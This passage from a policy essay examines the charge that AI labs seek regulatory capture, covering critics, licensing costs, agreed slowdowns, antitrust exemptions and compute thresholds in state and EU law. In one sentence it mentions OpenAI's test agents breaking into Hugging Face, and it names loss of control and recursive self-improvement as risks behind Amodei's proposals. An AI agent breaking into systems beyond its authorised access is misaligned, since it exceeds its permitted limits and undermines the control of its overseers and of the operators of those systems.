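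LeCun's employer, Meta, had a great deal at stake because it was giving away its Llama models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a kind of operating system for other companies' AI products, as Google's Android is for phones, and make money from additional services. A law against open release would have ended that plan.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman at Stanford, made the pretext claim most plainly. He told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He was more cautious in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, prepared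 for the forum that Casado addressed, where he conceded that some people who promote such fears are sincere. He then listed incentives to hype them. Large companies could use licensing or heavy reporting duties to "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits could raise money, and individuals could earn speakers' fees.

Having an incentive to exaggerate a risk doesn't prove that anyone has exaggerated it, so Ng also tried to show that the risk was tiny. He guessed that the chance of a leading AI system adopting a goal that involved wiping out humanity was less than 0.1 percent over the next century. He put the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it at under 1 percent, and the chance that it would gain the means at under 1 percent. Multiplying these gives a risk of less than one in ten million. Ng rightly called the exercise hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. Each later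 figure has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and a system clever enough to get past all the others would probably be good at getting weapons too. Most of the people he was criticising would also reject his first number.

Ng's proposals would still have regulated the big companies. He wanted regulators to focus on applications such as medical devices, and to demand more transparency from services with 100 million users than from projects with 100. Marcus had asked the Senate for something similar in May, including outside review before a product reached 100 million people. Ng had interests of his own, since he ran AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI start-ups.

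Many of these people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that autumn, and it eventually collected more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories admitted that bad actors can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. This is a claim only about effects, and the statement accuses nobody of bad faith.

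LeCun and Ng signed Mozilla's joint statement, as did people from a16z, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI, which all had a financial stake in open models. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa also signed, though they had no such stake. The coalition resembled those Yandle described, in which people with a financial interest and people with a moral one support the same cause. Mozilla belonged partly to both groups. *Written Submission* (Surman, 2023), its president's statement to the Senate, describes it as both a non-profit foundation and a technology company, and in March 2023 it had launched its own community for building open-source AI tools.

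### Critics who wanted more regulation

Investors and open-source developers usually concluded that governments should not regulate AI models. Other critics shared their concern about concentration in the AI industry but wanted regulation.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, responded in March 2023 to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. She and three of her co-authors said that fantasies of an AI apocalypse distracted from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data. Their criticism overlaps with the pretext claim because they also thought the warnings were inflated. But they objected that the warnings drew attention away from regulation they wanted,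 and licensing frontier models would not have met that objection.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, extended the accusation to open-model companies. In a 2023 paper with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, she argued that releasing a model does little to spread power while a few companies control the computing hardware and data needed to make one. She also argued that companies use the language of openness to shape regulation in their favour. On this view, Meta's talk of openness served much the same purpose as OpenAI's risk warnings.

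A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, was pleased that the American and British governments had just agreed to work together on AI safety, but feared that big technology companies would write the rules. The writer worried about governments "making rules that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity", which covers both kinds of capture.

These critics were closer to expert opinion than Andreessen was, judging by a small study from early 2024. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or no rules, and most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy yet. The researchers found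 some interviewees through referrals and personal contacts, so the results don't establish what experts in general believed. But they count against treating capture as a reason to avoid regulating. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

### Vance, Sacks and Anthropic

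The charge gained much influence when people who believed it took office. JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, raised it as a senator in July 2024. He worried that executives who warned Congress about AI's dangers would get rules that helped the incumbents at consumers' expense. As vice-president, he told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Vance was claiming that the warnings help incumbents and hinting that they are meant to. His question is fair, and Carpenter and Moss would have asked it too, but they would have wanted an answer before calling anything capture.

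David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

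The quarrel was over a California law, SB 53, which the governor had signed two weeks earlier. It required AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not produced one. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

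Amodei published a reply later that month. He said that Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until legislators exempted all but the biggest labs, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. For SB 53, this is a good answer to the claim about effect, because the cost of complying cannot bankrupt a start-up that is exempt. It is a weaker answer to the claim about intent, because Anthropic had been publishing its safety policy since 2023 and the law required little more of it. Sacks had a better case in his complaint about state regulation in general, because Anthropic had opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and other states might not exempt small companies.

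Sacks changed his argument over the following days. He wrote that the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states, which is a complaint about politics, not regulatory capture. Elon Musk, who owned the rival lab xAI, took Sacks's side. 404 Media thought many of the AI industry's critics would agree that "fear-mongering" served companies like Anthropic. But it considered the argument much less compelling from Sacks and Musk, who had found a better way to influence regulation for their own benefit by working for the president.

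### The autumn of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the heads of the leading labs were all calling for regulation, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that critics feared capture. It noted that the people with the most to lose from a slowdown were "the ones lobbying hardest for regulation". Axios offered this as grounds for suspicion, but it could equally count in the labs' favour, since they are taking a risk by asking for rules that could cause a slowdown.

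Then, on 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Musk had argued the other side less than a year before.

In a reply that Erick Erickson quoted in his September column, Sacks, who had left the White House post, accused the labs of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a weak test, because a company with a sincere view about how to make AI safe would also insist on its own framework. Erickson added that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb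 more easily than start-ups.

Conservatives had been receptive to this argument for years. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, had carried LeCun's warning on its blog after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. The American Conservative now compared Amodei's plan to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to keep prices high and tried to limit his scheme to firms with at least 50 employees, which the magazine called the "frontier" threshold of its day. The magazine allowed that Amodei might have some benevolent intentions but asked who would benefit. Stigler also inferred intentions from who benefits, a method Carpenter and Moss object to. The magazine's suggestion that open models might be the real target has even less support, since it acknowledges that Amodei's proposals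 do not mention them.

PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) revived Andreessen's older account that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government would work with "two or three big companies" and control the technology. Even if accurate, his accusation against the officials would show only that the government wanted a cartel. Showing that the labs took part would require separate evidence.

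Writers on the left made the charge in the same weeks but wanted a different remedy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the New Republic, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but objected to the industry policing itself. His argument does not depend on the intent and pretext claims, because a sincere executive with too much power worries him almost as much as a cynical one.

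Anti-monopoly writers were blunter. In October, Daniel Hanley, who has worked as a legal analyst for the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against corporate concentration, and Arnav Rao called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They still proposed a way to structure the labs' safety talks until Washington provided real leadership. Like Sacks, they thought the labs did not need the exemption. The charge of regulatory capture doesn't help much in deciding what to do about AI, even for people who accept it.

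### What an accuser's interest proves

Andreessen and Casado invest in technology companies, Ng builds AI start-ups, LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Sacks came from venture capital. We would have to discount everything they say if we applied the reasoning that several of them use against the labs. Wei and colleagues come close to doing so when they question the accusers' sincerity. But their suspicion is no better as evidence than Ng's suspicion of OpenAI, because both infer what people believe from what would make them money.

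A speaker's interest matters more when the public has to take his word for something. Howard's argument about licensing is all on the page, so anyone can look for the weak step, and its strength doesn't depend on what he owns. But Amodei told senators in 2023 that Anthropic's own study had found AI filling in some of the missing steps toward a bioweapon. Ng told them that he had spoken to biologists, and that most seemed to think making one would remain hard even with AI's help. Few senators could have checked either statement. The public also has to take Andreessen's word about his meetings with Biden officials. All three men may have been telling the truth, but each was reporting something that suited him, and a reader who wants outside confirmation from one should want it from the others.

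It also matters whether the interest or the belief came first. The Decoder defended LeCun by arguing that he was eminent enough to choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs and not Meta's strategy. He may even have started Meta's policy of open release. That seems reasonable, and it applies equally to Amodei, who left OpenAI to found a company that he meant to be more concerned with safety. People who think open models are safe tend to work on open models, and people who think AI is dangerous have founded labs that keep theirs closed. Their opinions would then match their financial interests even if money had never influenced those opinions.

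## How licensing and agreed slowdowns can protect large developers

Whether a licence would favour OpenAI or Anthropic depends on what compliance costs, how long approval takes, where the regulator gets its expertise, and how freely officials can choose who passes, rather than on what Altman or Amodei believes. An agreement among the leading labs to slow down raises a separate problem, because it could keep every firm in its current position.

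### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

If complying with a licence costs every developer the same amount, it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. A $20 million cost, for example, is 2 percent of a $1 billion annual budget and 40 percent of a $50 million one. The larger company might barely notice, while the smaller one has much less to spend on chips and researchers.

Some compliance costs grow with the firm. If these take a fraction *v* of every developer's budget *B*, and the remaining costs are a fixed amount *F*, then compliance takes up *F*/*B* + *v* of the budget. Because *v* is the same for everyone, only the fixed part favours large firms. That part could be substantial in AI, since a specialist who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen probably charges about the same whoever trained it.

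The gap widens if the large company already does what the law requires. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major labs already test their models before release and would be insane not to. If the $1 billion company already spends $15 million of the required $20 million, the law costs it another $5 million, or 0.5 percent of its budget, while a newcomer that does none of this work yet must still spend 40 percent of its own.

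AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post, applies this reasoning to the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord asks each company to monitor its models, run an internal verification team, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The post argues that every frontier lab already has all of this in place, while rivals would have to build it from scratch if Congress turned the accord into law. Only rivals covered by the law would face that burden, and the post does not show that small ones would be covered. It also criticizes the accord for asking less than the signatories had publicly demanded and for having no means of enforcement. That criticism is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

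Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that training a frontier model already costs far more than complying with a licence would. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of AI models, puts the cost of training a leading model at over $100 million and projects $1 billion by 2027 if trends hold. A company with $50 million cannot train such a model with or without a licence. For a company that can spend $1 billion on one training run, a $20 million compliance cost would add 2 percent.

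The other reply is that a firm below the threshold pays nothing, so its *F* and its burden are both zero. An analysis in Lawfare, a law and security publication, notes that Amodei has repeatedly stressed the need to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier.

These replies refute the claim that a licence for frontier models would bankrupt ordinary start-ups, but they are less convincing for the few companies that could plausibly challenge the labs. In the example above, a developer with $300 million that crosses the threshold for the first time would pay 6.7 percent, more than three times the incumbent's share, in the year when it most needs the money. If training costs fall and the threshold stays the same, smaller firms will start to cross it.

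The size of *F* also depends on how well the rules are written. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei admits that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He adds that a company can change a voluntary policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

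### Delay, expertise and discretion

Approval also takes time. Sacks calls a licensing regime a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A company that spends $50 million a year and has no other product loses about $4 million for every month it waits, while a company with last year's model on the market can keep selling it.

*Certified Safe* shows where the waiting would come in. It adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft:

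1. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of compute applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
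4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card stating the conditions on which the developer may release it.

The plan lists the burden of such a process among its five major challenges, and calls for agencies and companies to find ways to reduce it before the system starts. It also shows why a country might accept the delay. American commercial aviation had suffered only two fatalities since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this period to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects. Neither delay depended on drug companies wanting it.

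In his June essay, Amodei recommends FAA-style approval for AI models. In the same essay he complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work, and he fears that AI-designed drugs will create a backlog. He argues that the two cases differ because AI itself poses new dangers that emerge very fast, while its medical products may be safer than regulators expect. He may be right, but developers would still have to wait for approval, and anyone who accepts his criticism of drug regulators has reason to ask for a deadline on decisions about AI models.

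The regulator also has to learn what to look for. Dickinson quotes another legal scholar's view that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, which is one reason they must turn to industry experts. In the *Certified Safe* process, the developer designs the experiments for its own model to pass. This is sensible because the developer knows the model best, but the first two or three developers through the process would in effect teach the regulator what a proper experiment looks like. Later applicants would then have to meet standards based on another developer's model, even if nobody intended this.

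A regulator could hire independent testers instead, but few organisations know how to do the work. The American Conservative objects that Amodei's preferred evaluators, such as METR, have ties to him. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The magazine reports that it gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and none of this proves that it would favour Anthropic. But a rival that needed METR's approval to release a model would have a fair complaint, as Anthropic would if the evaluator had similar ties to OpenAI.

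Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it, and a government agency supervises it. An industry body for AI could pay industry salaries, which would help it recruit experts. But the influence of incumbents would be harder to avoid, since the largest members would probably pay the most and supply many of the people. The extent of that influence would depend heavily on how many board seats went to outsiders and whether the government could overrule the body.

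The last and most important factor is official discretion. Stigler's truckers and airlines could afford the paperwork, but officials rejected their applications. Dickinson describes how discretion can favour large companies without any favouritism written into the law. Making formal rules has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open to public view. A company with a large Washington office can find out what officials want, which a newcomer has to guess.

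*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Guha and colleagues argue that such proposals often don't fit the harms they are supposed to address, and that their goals often conflict. Licensing, for example, can make oversight easier at the expense of competition. Altman told Booker in 2023 that a small number of leading developers would be easier to watch. Those developers would also face less competition, so a legislature has to trade one goal against the other. Guha and colleagues wanted lawmakers to decide which harm a rule is for before choosing the rule, and did not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Matching a rule to a harm is hard when a single licence is supposed to deal with everything from bioweapons to bias.

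### What Amodei proposed in 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. In his June essay, Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was good enough at finding weaknesses in computer systems to threaten banks and infrastructure.

He proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for an agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft, hire people to try to break in, and report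 safety incidents promptly.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted on publication that the plan would bring new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance. The theft protections give these accusations some substance, because good security costs about as much for one valuable model as for five, and Anthropic already needs it. The threshold and the limits Amodei put on the blocking power count against the accusations. The power would cover only the four risks, with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which is meant to prevent the kind of discretion the airline board had. Whether that protection would work depends on the procedure, which the essay describes only vaguely.

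*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, shifted the focus from individual models to the speed of the whole industry. It gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face. It proposed that each lab first give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

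*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile Hot Air column, reports that a developer would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, not just before selling it. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, subject to a defined administrative process. The plan goes much further than the June proposal.

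The speed limit is the most original part. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a newly trained model could not help with research on future models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

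Freedom Bunker also reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also thinks that rules aimed only at frontier labs, which can afford many lawyers, would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. The first objection seems stronger to me. A defined administrative process limits officials only if someone can enforce it against them, and a government that regards a lab as a political enemy could interpret "unacceptable risk" very broadly. The second objection is weaker because rules that apply only to frontier labs would not restrict Argil unless it tried to become one.

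Two features of the November plan count against the view that Amodei wrote it to protect Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further, and as insisting that a company that obeyed the law should still be liable for harm it caused through lack of reasonable care. Industries that ask for regulation often want a single national rule that overrides state laws and a shield against lawsuits, and Anthropic would get neither. A cynic could answer that 50 different state laws also suit a company with many lawyers, but that would be an expensive way for Anthropic to hinder its rivals.

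Mowshowitz supports the plan but doubts that risk reports, tests or audits would constrain companies, because a company that wanted to game them could. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it uses "for real". If he is right about the incentives, the rules might do little to restrain the labs while burdening their rivals with paperwork.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the November essay. The rise is weak evidence that the market expected regulation to help Anthropic, because the essay also announced a delay to the company's next model, which may have reassured shareholders. The shares were also moving a lot already, having fallen below their $83 offer price only the week before.

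### When officials restricted Anthropic

In June 2026, the month of Amodei's first essay, US officials restricted the models of Anthropic, the company that had asked most insistently for regulation. If the capture theory means that the labs already had the government working for them, this is strong evidence against it.

The claim that regulation protects large developers can still be true when officials restrict one of them, because the claim is about large developers as a group. Restricting Anthropic helps OpenAI and Google, which can serve its customers the next day. It does very little for a start-up that has no comparable model, so the market is no easier to enter.

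The case against the intent claim is better but not conclusive. Five months after officials had restricted his models, Amodei asked Congress to let the government block training as well as release. Someone who wanted only friendly regulators would have had reason to reconsider that request. However, a company in his position might also prefer a law with fixed grounds and a proper procedure to officials who act as they please. That motive would be self-interested, but it would have nothing to do with keeping out competitors, and start-ups would benefit from the same protection.

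### How a slowdown could freeze the ranking

Licensing affects which firms can start developing frontier models, while an agreed slowdown affects how the firms already developing them rank against each other. For example, if lab A scores 100 on some measure of capability and gains 10 points every six months, while lab B scores 90 and gains 15, B catches up in a year. If they agree to gain no more than 5 points every six months, and both gain the full 5, A stays 10 points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts.

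An agreed slowdown would also save the labs money. Each lab spends heavily because it expects the others to, and if they all slowed down, each could spend less without losing customers to the rest. Economists would expect firms to like such an agreement for reasons unrelated to safety, which is why competition law forbids it in most industries.

Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He presumably means that no lab would fall behind for behaving responsibly. A critic can read this as a promise that whoever is ahead will stay there. Both readings are accurate, because an equal slowdown removes the penalty for caution and also keeps the leader ahead.

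A freeze would help Anthropic if its rivals are catching up, but hurt it if it is pulling away from them. Anthropic was ahead when Karpf wrote in September, but its lead was less clear by late November. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and, according to Freedom Bunker, said the last of them ranked first on an independent index of coding ability.

The design of a slowdown affects who benefits, as does its timing. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei favours checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance until its developer had shown that it had specific safety properties. The leading developer would reach each checkpoint first and have to wait while its competitors narrowed the gap. This might benefit the second-placed lab, particularly if the leader has already worked out how to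 pass.

The speed limit might also favour labs that are behind the leader. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers only new models that "advance the frontier". If Congress used similar wording, a lab that only matched the best existing model could use its model for research immediately, while the lab that had set the record would have to wait up to three months. Amodei says the American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so that wait could erase most of a lead. If Congress applied the wait to every lab's new models, the labs' ranking would be much more likely to stay the same.

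If only some developers agreed to slow down, the others could catch up. Stigler's oil refiners had the same problem with cash subsidies. An agreed slowdown therefore works as a cartel only if something also holds back the outsiders. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as writing that the best method of pacing is regulation of all US frontier companies, because this covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A cartel would want this, but so would anyone who sincerely thought that an unsafe model from a developer outside the agreement could do as much damage as one from a developer inside it.

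### The antitrust waiver

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei did in his September essay, where he acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

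The main legal obstacle to an agreed slowdown is the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output or holding back innovation. An existing statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection. Felstead (2026) made the same point in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in June after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause.

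Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the labs want. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wanted limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Koenig (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The scope matters because agreeing on when to release models reduces competition, while sharing a warning about a hacking technique does not.

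"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the labs' sincerity. His remark describes the effects well, because regulation could hold back outsiders while the exemption let the large labs make agreements with each other. It doesn't establish a motive, since someone who believed that the danger was real and that the race was making it worse would ask for the same two things.

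Other current and former enforcers thought the law already allowed what the labs needed. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the labs do not have to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so no exemption is needed. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, invited any frontier lab with a concern to discuss it.

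Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, but that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter them even when cooperation would be plainly beneficial. An article in Lawfare adds that this caution is especially harmful in an industry where competition already rewards cutting corners. It suggests that Congress could create an antitrust safe harbour, modelled on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

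*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill of roughly this kind in July 2026, with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Most critics of the waiver could probably accept that. The Justice Department and the FTC told companies in 2014 that sharing technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, as long as they did not share information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Mondaq suggests similar limits for AI: defining the project narrowly, restricting the exchange of sensitive commercial information, leaving each company to make its own decisions, and checking whether the arrangement shuts anyone out. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a defined plan in advance. A November debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI &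 Antitrust* (2026), considered much the same choice between existing law and clearer guidance.

None of this would allow the slowdown itself. According to Mondaq, the 2014 policy does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or the timing of releases. Amodei wants the labs to limit all three. A requirement that each company make its own decisions would rule out a joint limit.

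Congress could limit the pace of AI development itself, so the labs would not need an agreement among themselves. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, so the labs could ask for the limit jointly without an antitrust waiver. However, Amodei complains in his June essay that Congress can take years to act while AI changes completely, and someone who expects a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months may see a private agreement as the only option fast enough. But under a private agreement, the labs would choose the limit and decide who had broken it.

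## How compute thresholds decide who carries the burden

Amodei's June plan would require testing for every model above a compute threshold, and three American states have already written such a threshold into law. A fixed threshold can exempt start-ups today but cover much smaller companies than it does now once computing gets cheaper. Critics who say the rule burdens small companies could therefore be right later, even if its defenders are right today.

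### What a FLOP count measures

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Analysts can estimate the total for a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. They can also estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is about that size, took 3.8 × 10^25.

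Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. A big training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, so it is hard to hide. Governments can measure computing power and block a buyer from getting chips, and very few companies make the chips. Sastry and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, which a critic could hold against them. But they also warn that badly designed compute rules could centralise power, and advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing.

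A developer can also estimate its compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count this as an advantage because a company can find out early whether a law will cover it. They add that data-centre operators may be able to check the figure. Outside checks matter because an earlier New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

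### Five rules compared

The state laws use two tests, one for compute and one for revenue. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It reserves the heavier duties for "large" developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York adopted both tests when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, described in Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

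| Rule | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Report to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for heavier duties | All: publish a short report on each model, report critical incidents within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
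| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million or more for heavier duties | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also help pay for the oversight office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for heavier duties | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also an independent audit every year | Begins on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

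The federal order placed no burden on developers at first. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that no model had yet reached the order's main compute threshold. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A company that crosses the 10^26 threshold but earns less than $500 million has few duties under the state laws. SB 53 requires it to publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which can go in the "model card" that developers often publish anyway. The company must also report critical incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. New York exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

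The expensive duties fall on large developers. In New York, they share the running costs of the new oversight office. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to having private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" in Illinois's annual audits. But a start-up would not have to pay those auditors. The effect claim is wrong about what these three laws do to start-ups now.

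The claim is stronger against the EU's rule, which has a threshold ten times lower and no revenue test. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25, including some from Mistral, Inflection and the oil company Aramco as well as the leading labs. Only two had estimates above 10^26. Epoch put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok-3 was the first model in its data to pass 10^26, though xAI was only about two years old. A compute threshold covers the developers that use the most compute for training, and these can include newcomers.

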